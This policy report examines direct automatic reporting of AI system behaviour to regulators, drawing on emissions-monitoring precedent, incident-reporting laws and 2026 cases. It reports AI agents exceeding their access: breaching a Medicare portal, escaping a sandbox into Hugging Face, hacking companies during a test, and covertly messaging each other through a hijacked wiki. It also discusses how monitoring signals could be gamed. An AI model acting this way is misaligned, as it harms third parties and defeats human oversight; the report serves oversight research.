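# Automatic reporting of AI system behaviour directly to regulators

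## What direct reporting to regulators means

Under automatic reporting to regulators, instruments record how a plant, machine or piece of software behaves, and a public authority routinely receives the readings. American power stations have worked under such rules since the 1990s, but AI companies mostly have not. Regulators learn about deployed AI systems largely from the developers, who have wide discretion over what to look for, what counts as reportable, when to report and to whom. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) says that governments "must rely on" whatever developers volunteer.

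Telemetry is the automatic sending of measurements. In regulator-facing telemetry, hardware or software automatically records measurements of a system's behaviour, which reach a regulator continuously or on a fixed schedule. The strictest form is a direct feed, in which readings go straight from the instrument to the regulator and the operator (the company running the system) cannot review or withhold them.

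### Four arrangements, one event

Regulators can also get automatically recorded data in less direct ways. The least demanding is for the company to keep the data andergulators to request it. The EU AI Act takes this approach with logs, which are files in which software records events as they happen. Providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many uses in hiring and critical infrastructure, must give an authority access to these logs "upon a reasoned request". Article 19, reproduced in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act, requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months. Both duties cover only logs under the provider's control.

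An incident report is a notice a company sends after concluding that a reportable event occurred. Most current AI reporting laws use incident reports, which have a long history in other fields. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists precedents in aviation, road vehicles, vaccines and cybersecurity, and explains that these systems define in advance the conditions under which someone should report, such as actual harm.

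Operator-submitted data comes closer to a direct feed. Instruments take the readings automatically, but the regulated company compiles, certifies and submits them. If it submits them on a fixed schedule, this is still telemetry in the broad sense, although the company sees all the data before the regulator does.

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. Suppose a company allows its agent to contact a short list of approved servers. At 02:14 on 3 March, the agent connects to a server outside the list, sends it 40 megabytes of data and disconnects. This case is invented, but Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported a real and more serious one, in which an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government site in June 2026.

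| Arrangement | What the regulator receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Logs kept and shown on request | Nothing, unless it asks; then the log entry, if the company still has it | After a request. With a six-month retention rule, the entry may be gone by early September |
| Incident report | A written account of the connection, its cause and the remedy | Once the company has noticed the event, investigated it and judged it reportable; otherwise never |
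| Operator-submitted data | One more event in a certified total for January to March | After the quarter ends and the company files |
| Direct feed | The entry itself: time, address and volume of data, with no explanation | Within seconds or hours, depending on the design, and perhaps before the company has noticed |

The direct feed is the fastest of the four but gives the least context for what it records. A line recording 40 megabytes sent to an unknown address looks the same whether the agent leaked medical records or clumsily fetched a software component. An official has to ask the company which happened, and will then want much of the information that a good incident report contains.

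Direct reporting is also limited by the form the data must take. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on how officials might oversee AI developers, gives the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American brokers. It receives automated reports of all transactions in US securities markets and searches them by algorithm, because there are too many for staff to read. The essay argues that this is feasible only when the data is highly standardised, and that standardised data misses the unexpected. The regulator learns of the 3 March incident because somebody decided beforehand to count connections to unapproved servers. If the agent had done its damage through an approved server, the feed would not have shown it. A direct feed therefore removes the developer's discretion over individual reports, but what the regulator learns still depends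 heavily on whoever wrote the specification.

### Continuous emissions monitoring as the main precedent

The longest-running model for direct reporting is the continuous emissions monitoring system (CEMS), which consists of instruments that measure pollutants and gas flow in a smokestack and software that records the readings. In the United States, a regulation known as Part 75 governs these systems. According to its *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009), the Environmental Protection Agency first published the regulation in January 1993 to support the Acid Rain Program, which covers fossil-fuel generating units above 25 megawatts. The programme caps total sulphur dioxide emissions and divides the cap into tradable allowances of one ton each. Every plant must hold at least one allowance for each ton it emits. A plant's readings therefore determine how many allowances it must surrender,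 so both the regulator and the plant's competitors have a reason to care whether they are accurate.

In the American system, instruments measure emissions continuously, but the plant submits the data at the end of each quarter, so it is operator-submitted data rather than a direct feed. Other countries have moved closer to real time. Dialogue Earth's *People power monitoring pollution in China* describes a ministry-run system that tracks about 25,000 major plants responsible for more than 75% of industrial emissions. The system automatically flags readings above the limit in red and shows each plant's status to officials and the public as it changes. CEEW's *Assessing Effectiveness of India's Industrial Emission Monitoring Systems* (2024) describes how Indian monitors send stack readings at frequent intervals to state and central pollution boards.

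### The measurement chain

Six steps separate an event from a regulator's decision, and they are much the same whether the regulator is monitoring a chimney or an AI agent. A fault in any step can make the final figure useless.

The reporting chain begins with the quantity measured. For sulphur dioxide this is mass, which is measured the same way everywhere. A count of "connections to unapproved servers" is less consistent because it depends on the approved list, and a company that approved every server on the internet would truthfully report zero.

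The collection point is the place in the system where the instrument sits. A probe in a smokestack measures only the gas that passes it, so auditors who follow EPA's *Part 75 CEMS Desk Audit Guide* (2022) ask a plant for diagrams of all its stacks and ducts, including any bypasses. An AI agent's connections might leave a trace in its own activity log, at the company's network gateway or with the cloud provider that hosts it. If the agent has a second route to the internet, some connections could miss the instrument, just as gas in a bypass stack can miss the probe.

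Recording software then turns signals into stored values. At a power plant, a data acquisition and handling system does this, and standard audit questions include whether and how it corrects the measured data before reporting. Software that monitors an agent may likewise log each connection separately or merge a hundred attempts into one line, and it may keep the destination address but not the amount of data transferred. These settings determine what anyone can reconstruct later.

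Transmission sends the record to the regulator, and it is where a direct feed differs from operator-submitted data. A plant's staff send a quarterly file through software that EPA prescribes, whereas a direct feed would need a channel that the operator cannot pause or edit.

Validation means checking whether the reported data is believable. It starts at the plant, with regular tests of the instruments. EPA's submission software then runs thousands of electronic checks for arithmetic errors, missing test results and inconsistencies, and sends the plant a feedback report. After submission, agency staff look for data that satisfies the rules but still looks wrong, such as a value that repeats for a long time or a steady fall in carbon dioxide concentration, which may mean that the monitoring system has a leak. Staff sometimes compare the data with figures companies reported to the Energy Information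 Administration, a separate federal body. An AI regulator could look for similar signs, such as a run of zeros in a month when use of the agent doubled.

The last step is responding to the data. When EPA analysts find something unusual, they work with the plant to trace the cause and, if necessary, have it resubmit the data. They may also select the plant for an audit, which can take 12 to 16 weeks when done remotely. That pace is tolerable for emissions measured in tons per year, but it would do little to stop an AI agent that is still sending data to a stranger's server. A regime for agents would need someone with the authority to act on a reading the same day. Otherwise, its value would lie in spotting patterns afterwards.

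### How the idea entered AI governance

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor AI continuously in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), before the current generation of agents. They argued that AI was surprising governments because they lacked detailed and timely information, and that governments should build their own capacity to collect it. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as measurement over time. Their main example was face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project found that commercial systems performed unevenly across gender and skin type, and in 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found large demographic disparities. Both were periodic audits, but companies update their systems all the time,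 so Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests continually.

That stream would not have come from developers. The paper specified in a footnote that governments would examine commercially available products and would not seek information that an ordinary customer couldn't get. This avoids most disputes over trade secrets and customer privacy, and it gives the company no say in the results. The drawback is that a test only shows how a product behaves for the tester. Outside testing would not have found the connection on 3 March, which happened once, on one company's machines, during somebody else's task.

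Three years later, *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024), an article for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considered data that only companies hold. Stein and Dunlop pointed out that the firms that host models know which businesses use them, application providers know how people use the product, and users and affected people experience the harm. As a precedent, they cited the UK's Office for National Statistics, which continuously receives anonymised payment data from card companies. They acknowledged the main objection, that government scanning of people's conversations with AI would limit political freedom, and noted arguments for monitoring use only by businesses that deploy autonomous agents or operate in high-risk industries. A record of an agent's network connections fits that narrower scope fairly well, since it need not contain anyone's conversation.

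*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) developed this into a fuller scheme. It proposed that governments link information on how businesses integrate models, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow, and that they tie the findings to specific remedies. In the agent example, a complaint from the owner of the outside server could lead back to the developer's activity logs, helped by identifiers that agents would carry to show which developer is accountable. Companies might supply the data voluntarily in aggregated streams, on the model of payment data, or under legal mandates. Voluntary streams are quicker to arrange, but the paper warned that they depend on goodwill and may be biased towards the companies that provide the most data.

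The data points Stein and colleagues suggested included the volume of use by economic sector, how much applications use tools such as web browsers, and statistics on misuse, for example declined requests and closed accounts. They observed that a duty to report misuse may give companies a reason to detect less of it. Automatic delivery would not fix this by itself, because if the count comes from a company's own filters, the company can lower it by loosening them. Stein and colleagues were mostly describing operator-submitted data that companies would aggregate.

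Later proposals come closer to a direct feed, but not one for model behaviour. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that regulators could have access to data about developers' internal monitoring systems, as one layer beneath supervision by officials with broad rights to information. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) goes further on access, but its subject is the sustainability of AI infrastructure. It proposes that real-time telemetry replace retrospective self-reporting as the authoritative evidence of compliance, with regulators reading it directly or through certified auditors. It adds that most jurisdictions lack the technical expertise to judge whether such a data pipeline is sound, which would be at least as hard for a pipeline reporting the behaviour of agents.

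### The legal position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no known law requires general-purpose AI, the broadly capable models behind chatbots and agents, to send behavioural data directly to regulators. The evidence for this is strongest in the European Union and the United States. The EU AI Act's rule on automatic logs applies to high-risk systems, and authorities must request the logs. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how the 2025 frontier AI rules in both places treat systems that companies use internally. They found that the rules rely on compliance assessments at a single point in time, which fail to capture how those systems keep changing. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and the commitments that Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* were internal controls, audits and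 board oversight. For the rest of the world, the finding is based on the lack of any reported example. This is weaker evidence, particularly for China, where the state already runs a real-time system of this kind for smokestacks.

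## Finding where developers decide what regulators learn

Before an incident report reaches a regulator, the developer has decided whether to look for that kind of behaviour, whether the event is reportable, when to report it, and whom to tell. Any one of these decisions can keep the regulator uninformed. If a company never searches its logs, it has nothing to classify. Even if it finds an event, classifies it correctly and writes it up, it can still send the report to an inbox that nobody opens until the following afternoon, as happened in Australia in September 2026.

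A direct feed is worth building only if it removes some of these decisions from the company's control. How many it would remove depends on what the law already settles and where delays arose in real cases.

### What the law leaves to the developer

| Law | When it applies | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most powerful ones) | Since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | "Serious incidents" | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
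| California, SB 53 | Now | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | From the beginning of 2027 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours |
| Australia | No duty yet; bill planned for 2027 | Perhaps misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents | Not set |

Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agent has broken out of a test environment, so the American duties come from the states.

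The law is weakest on whether developers must look for incidents. The closest thing to an obligation is the EU rule that high-risk systems keep automatic logs, which does not apply yet. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's bulletin, the recent AI Omnibus amendment postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in an annex to the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. A developer could also keep logs without reading them. Developers of systemic-risk models must already track and report serious incidents, but they choose how to search for them. The reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they never start for incidents it misses because it didn't look.

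Whether an event counts depends mostly on harm. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 treats loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the other events on its list also involve injury or catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta concluded that no breakout so far had clearly met that standard. The European definition is somewhat wider, covering death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission says in non-binding guidance that cybersecurity breaches count too.

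TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a second gap in European law. The duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market, so a developer can argue that they do not cover an incident involving a model still in the laboratory, however serious.

The deadlines leave companies less discretion than the definitions do, and newer deadlines tend to be shorter. Each regime directs reports to its own authorities. A developer with a serious incident in Europe reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. If an agent running on American servers breaks into a computer in Sydney, no Australian rule yet obliges its developer to tell anyone there. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament that notification was currently at their discretion, according to Reuters'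 *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026).

Some of this latitude is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that under the law, frontier companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the expertise, while public bodies check their claims. Public bodies need information to do this, and the report's list of remaining work includes making sure that California receives enough information about serious incidents.

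### The Medicare breach, interval by interval

The best-documented case is the OpenAI agent that entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November 2026 the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, eastern Australian time, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quoted the company's description of the task, which was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding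 the figure, gained access to non-public parts of the portal and went on searching there. (Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

| Interval | Length | What happened | Would a direct feed have removed the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had records of the run but had not identified the breach | Only if the feed covered internal training and could tell this access from ordinary browsing |
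| 12 August to 10 September | About 29 days | OpenAI investigated before notifying Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Yes, if the feed had caught the event in June or carried OpenAI's internal incident entries |
| 10 to 11 September | 35½ hours | The email sat in an inbox that staff checked once a day | Yes, if somebody was watching the feed |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia tested whether the flaw was real | No |
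| 15 to 22 September | 7 days | The news moved through government; Services Australia had not yet contacted OpenAI for details | No |

The 54 days are an upper limit, because OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August and may have spotted the breach somewhat earlier. Even so, roughly two-thirds of the 83 days between the breach and the email passed before the company is known to have identified it, and a reporting deadline cannot shorten that part. If New York's 72-hour rule had applied and had covered the event, the 72 hours would have started around 12 August, and the report would have been due on 15 August, 57 days after the breach. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due on 27 August.

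OpenAI found the breach through a review it chose to carry out. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the company then began searching back through what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. By October OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review and using around 7,000 dedicated processors to search about 50 petabytes of data, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A feed that simply copied raw logs to a regulator would have left the same search to an office with far less computing power. To be useful in June, the feed would have had to carry a narrower reading that somebody had already designed to stand out.

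A list of the servers the agent contacted would probably not have stood out, because the agent's job was to read published statistics and Services Australia publishes them on the Medicare portal. Detecting the activity would have required examining what the agent did on the site. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) quotes an apology in which OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. OpenAI was judging its own system, and it already knew what to look for. But if it is right, and if the same alert had gone to a regulator at the same time, officials could have known on 19 June.

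Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. A count of failed attempts to pass access controls might therefore have given an even earlier signal, before any breach took place. OpenAI later decided that this incident did not meet its own criterion for disclosure, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". The downloaded material does appear to have been public, so the decision is defensible if the test is damage done, but much harder to defend if the purpose of reporting is to give warning.

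### The email's path through government

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. It was five paragraphs long, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), and it described the flaw and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia's security team opened it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday and began validating the flaw on Monday. On Tuesday the agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cyber defence. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach the next day.

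A feed with a fixed recipient and a known format would have bypassed the tip-off inbox, but its readings would still have needed validation. That might have taken longer, because a reading alone would have lacked the email's account of what the model had done. The feed also would not have settled which official should tell which minister.

It is also unclear whether the feed would have gone to Australia, which had no AI regulator in June. A feed from OpenAI to an office in Sacramento or Brussels would have helped Services Australia only if that office had recognised an Australian government address and had an arrangement for passing on the warning. This is a general problem, since OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. With a direct feed, the developer no longer chooses who receives the information,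 but the regulator has to find the victim.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards testified that the company had searched for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. The inquiry had no independent record to check this against, so it had little choice but to accept Anthropic's word.

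### Hugging Face, the German wiki and Gemini

In July 2026 Hugging Face announced that OpenAI's agents had breached its systems. OpenAI confirmed this five days later, Smalley and Greig reported. No regulator's instrument played any part, and the public first learned of the breach from Hugging Face's announcement.

California officials concluded that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. It fell short because SB 53's definition of loss of control excludes a break-in that injures nobody, even when an AI company's agents carry it out against another company. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, regards it as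 a mistake that California settled for a narrower act after the governor vetoed a broader bill. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

In Europe OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether the Act's list of harms required the company to report the hack at all. The second gap also applies, because OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model that it never released. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But in this case it was following up a report that OpenAI may not have been required to send.

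In the German case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after a Reuters investigation (summarised in Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). By then, the company's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI later filed an incident report with the European Commission. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The legal standard is "without undue delay", and outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met it unless they know that date.

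Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover did measurable harm, and TNW observed that an event of this kind has no obvious reporting deadline. Yet it may be the easiest of the 2026 incidents for an instrument to detect. A single outside site received 18,000 posts in two months, or about 300 a day. A simple counter of what agents write to the internet would have detected that without anyone first having to decide whether it was harmful.

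Google's case adds the complication that the developer may not be the one running the test. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta wrote that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A feed that drew only on Google's logs of its internal tests could have missed the event entirely. A rule would have to specify whether the tester, the developer or both must report, because otherwise each could reasonably assume that the other had done so.

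GovAI noted that the public had learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, which suggests that most of these events did not become public through the reporting laws. The laws may still have been useful, since regulators may have received reports they did not publish.

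### Why the companies waited

OpenAI's main reason for the 29 days was that it had not finished investigating. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. OpenAI's written apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident", and Kwon also pointed to its novelty.

There are some good reasons to wait before sending a warning. A premature warning can send a security team looking for a flaw that does not exist, and even with a fairly specific email, Services Australia took until the following Tuesday to confirm this flaw. A company that reviews billions of runs will also find many ambiguous events, and if it forwards them all, the serious ones may be overlooked.

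This case is evidence against waiting a month, though. After those weeks of investigation, the email of 10 September stated that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. The company's statement at the end of September, as Gibson relayed it, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the intervening weeks, or may have used the word differently. Either way, the delay did not produce a final account, and Services Australia could have started closing the hole in August with a partial one. Kwon came to much the same view, telling the inquiry that it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

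A direct feed would settle this argument because it would send readings to the regulator without waiting for an investigation. Early readings are useful when the victim can act on knowing only that an intrusion happened, as Services Australia could have. But an official could also spend a week on a reading that turns out to mean nothing.

The companies' other reason was the lack of an agreed standard. When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki takeover, it said it was past time for the industry to agree on how to report such events and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. The complaint is partly fair, because no law specified what OpenAI should do with 18,000 harmless-looking posts, and in the Australian cases it applied a criterion of its own. The lack of a standard explains why a company might be unsure whether it must report, but not why a company that has decided to report, as OpenAI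 had with Services Australia, would take weeks to do so or choose a public inbox.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Their support is not surprising, because a clear duty would bind their competitors equally and spare them the choice between disclosing embarrassing incidents voluntarily and having a newspaper expose them. An incident-reporting law would also be less of a burden than an automatic feed to regulators, since the companies would still look for incidents themselves.

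### Proposals to narrow the discretion

The most specific reform plan comes from GovAI, whose brief makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU. Two of them would require companies to report near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these would give companies something much closer to a clear duty to report the failed attempts on the Institute of Health and Welfare, the Medicare breach and the Hugging Face break-in.

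The brief also recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve and require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator. Preservation matters because OpenAI could discover the June breach in August only because it still had the records to search. Better tracing would reduce developers' control over who is told, since a victim who can identify the agent in its own logs doesn't have to wait for the developer to make contact.

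GovAI's remaining proposals include independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, plans to fix the failures, follow-up to ensure that developers carry out those plans, and a way to share the lessons across the industry. It also suggests pilot "safe harbour" schemes, which would give companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports. None of the seven recommendations calls for automatic transmission to a regulator.

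Australia is moving in a similar direction but has committed to less than some headlines suggested. On 10 November 2026 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced that AI companies would have to report breaches. The relevant recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation sets no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 and create an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties.

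Still, the wording names misaligned behaviour separately from cyber incidents. Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor in terms of personal privacy, and a threshold like California's would have excluded it. A duty to report misaligned behaviour could cover both that breach and something like the German wiki, depending on how the bill defines the term.

Two of the Australian recommendations may conflict. One is that officials explore protections for companies that promptly disclose incidents and near misses. The other is that they consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The threat of prosecution gives a company a reason to watch its models closely, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to be careful about what staff write down, unless the protections are broad enough to cover an honest early report.

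In October a parliamentary committee went further. Its early advice to Albanese recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This is the only one of the Australian proposals under which someone other than the developer could be the first to notice an event.

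The other proposals mostly tighten the rules on what counts, when to report and whom to tell. They leave the company to decide how hard to look. Stein and colleagues noted an incentive to detect less, which a wider duty could strengthen. OpenAI, for example, chose to carry out its retrospective search, which was expensive and led to a national scandal. A regulator who wants such a search to happen whether or not the company chooses to do it would have to specify in advance which behaviour the developer's instruments must record, including behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone.

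## Choosing what to measure

A quantity suited to telemetry has a fixed unit, so a reading of 40 means the same thing at different companies and in different years. It has a known link to harm. A company can't easily change the reading without changing the behaviour. Officials can also interpret it without reading much of what users wrote.

Sulphur dioxide in a smokestack is largely suitable for automatic measurement. It can be measured by mass, and it causes acid rain and irritates lungs. The damage from one ton depends on the wind and on who lives downwind, but more of it is worse almost everywhere. A plant can't relabel the gas, so anyone who wants a false reading has to interfere with the instrument or send the gas around it. Monitoring flue gas also doesn't expose anyone's private correspondence.

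### Nine candidate signals

No single AI signal does as well on all four tests.

| Signal | Unit | Link to harm | How a company could shift the reading without changing behaviour | Need for users' content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage volume | Fixed, once a rule picks conversations, requests or hours | Weak | Move use to a product outside the count | None |
| Model version | Poor, since each company decides what makes a new version | Indirect | Retrain the model and keep the old name | None |
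| Safeguard uptime | Minutes | Moderate | Leave the filter on and loosen it | None |
| Classifier alerts | Varies with the classifier and its settings | Potentially strong | Make the classifier less sensitive | High: software reads it all, and officials need some to check an alert |
| Refusals | Poor, since many are partial | Ambiguous | Train the model to answer vaguely instead of refusing | Same as for alerts |
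| Agents' tool calls | Moderate, since one call can do one thing or hundreds | Weak in total, stronger for particular tools | Bundle many actions into one call | Low for counts |
| Outside connections | Good, given a fixed list of approved servers | Strong where agents should have no internet access, weak elsewhere | Lengthen the list | Low: addresses and data volumes |
| Permission changes | Good, where systems log them | Moderate | Grant wide permissions at the start | None |
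| Alerts from the developer's own monitors | Differs between companies | Potentially the strongest | Narrow what the monitor looks for, or downgrade the severity | High, if officials want to check them |

Companies already record much of their AI systems' behaviour for their own purposes. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (2025), a post on AI oversight in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, divides this data into logs of single events, traces that follow one request through all its steps, and metrics such as error rates. It argues that regulators should start from what companies already measure, and suggests that a company could meet an EU monitoring duty by giving officials a secure, limited view of its own telemetry. This would cost little, and a company that falsified the data would be misleading its own engineers. But each company measures what matters to its business and defines its own terms, so a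 regulator that adopted these measures unchanged would often have no common unit for comparing companies.

Readings have to come from the software around the model, because a model's account of its own telemetry is just more model output. The post's author asked ChatGPT for the usage data it held on their account, then calculated the same figures from the account's exported records. ChatGPT reported 24 active days, but the records showed 29, and most of the other figures differed too.

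The other signals are hard to interpret without usage volume and model version, though these two indicate almost nothing about harm on their own. If alerts rise from 600 in March to 1,200 in April, the cause may be that twice as many people used the product or that the company replaced the model on 1 April. Stein and colleagues cautioned that figures on total use are coarse and that a survey may be enough. A survey is reasonable for tracking adoption, but it can't supply the denominator for a daily count.

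Measuring safeguard uptime has a precedent in finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority monitors the uptime of payment providers such as Visa. Stein and colleagues cited this in support of collecting downtime figures from the firms that host AI models. The same measurement could apply to a content filter. An uptime of 99.97% over a 30-day month would mean the filter was off for about 13 minutes. A regulator could not tell from this figure whether anything bad happened in those 13 minutes, or how strict the filter was the rest of the time.

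The value of counting connections depends on what the agents are supposed to be doing. In the Medicare case, the agent's task was to search the web, so outside connections were normal. The Hugging Face break-in began in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep the models off the internet, so even one outside connection would have been worth an alert, whatever the agent was doing. A rule could require developers to declare for each run whether agents may access the internet, and count connections only from runs where they may not. A company could escape the count by declaring that every run has access, but the regulator would see those declarations.

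Even that count would have started late. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the first strange behaviour to May, when agents began passing messages to one another through an internal server for software packages. In early July they compromised the server and caused an outage. None of this needed an outside connection, so an instrument at the company's outer boundary would have recorded nothing until agents exploited another flaw in the same software and got out.

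Tool calls are closer to the agent's work, and Stein and colleagues regard them as a sign of how autonomously an application could operate. But the number of calls depends on how the agent does a task. An agent that fetches 500 web pages one at a time makes 500 calls, while an agent that writes a short script to fetch them may make only one, even though it is arguably more capable.

### Counts and judgements

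In the invented example of 3 March, whether the agent connected to the unapproved server is a question of fact, while whether it leaked data is a judgement. Telemetry can include both kinds of information, but they are prone to different errors.

A count can be incomplete or badly defined. But officials can read and criticise the written definition, and once they settle it, two honest companies with the same traffic will report the same number.

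Judgements at this scale come from a classifier, software that sorts text or actions into categories. It typically scores each conversation, say between 0 and 1, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. For agents, the classifier is now often another AI model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says it is typical for one frontier agent to review another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. Two honest companies with identical traffic could report very different numbers of alerts because they use different classifiers, or the same classifier with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9.

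An alert count should therefore be reported with, at a minimum, the classifier's version, its threshold and the number of conversations it screened, so that an official can see when a drop in alerts coincides with a change in settings. A regulator could also require every developer to run the same classifier. All the counts would then use the same unit, but developers could train their models to avoid triggering the classifier, and its error rate would still have to be measured separately.

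Each refusal records the model's own decision that a request was unacceptable, so the number of refusals depends on the model as well as its users. A rise may mean more malicious users or a more cautious model, and a fall may mean that misuse has declined or that the model has started to comply. Stein and colleagues suggested using such figures to measure both the scale of misuse and how well safeguards work, but an official can't tell from one number which of the two has changed. They also warned that misuse data could inform attackers, which is a reason to be careful about publishing such data.

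### False alarms at a billion conversations a day

Suppose people have one billion conversations a day with a company's products, and one in a million is harmful. Most people would call a classifier accurate if it detected 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones.

On an average day there are 1,000 harmful conversations, and the classifier flags 900 of them. It also flags about one million (0.1%) of the other 999,999,000. The regulator receives roughly 1,000,900 alerts, and about one in 1,100 is real. If each alert took an official one minute to check, more than 2,000 people would have to work an eight-hour shift to check one day's alerts.

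The general formula is short. If p is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the share of those that the classifier detects, and f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When harm is very rare, the share of alerts that are real is close to p × d ÷ f. Better detection hardly helps, because d is already 0.9 and can't exceed 1. Lowering the false-alarm rate, f, helps far more. For half the alerts to be real in this example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 1.1 million harmless conversations, roughly a thousandth of its current rate.

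Two practical ways to improve the result are to pass every alert through a second filter and to apply the classifier only where harm is more common. Suppose an agent tries to get past an access control in one million of the day's conversations, and these include 500 of the 1,000 harmful ones.

| Design | Real alerts per day | False alerts per day | Share real | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
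| One classifier on everything | 900 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 100 |
| Second filter that keeps 90% of real alerts and 0.1% of false ones | 810 | 1,000 | 45% | 190 |
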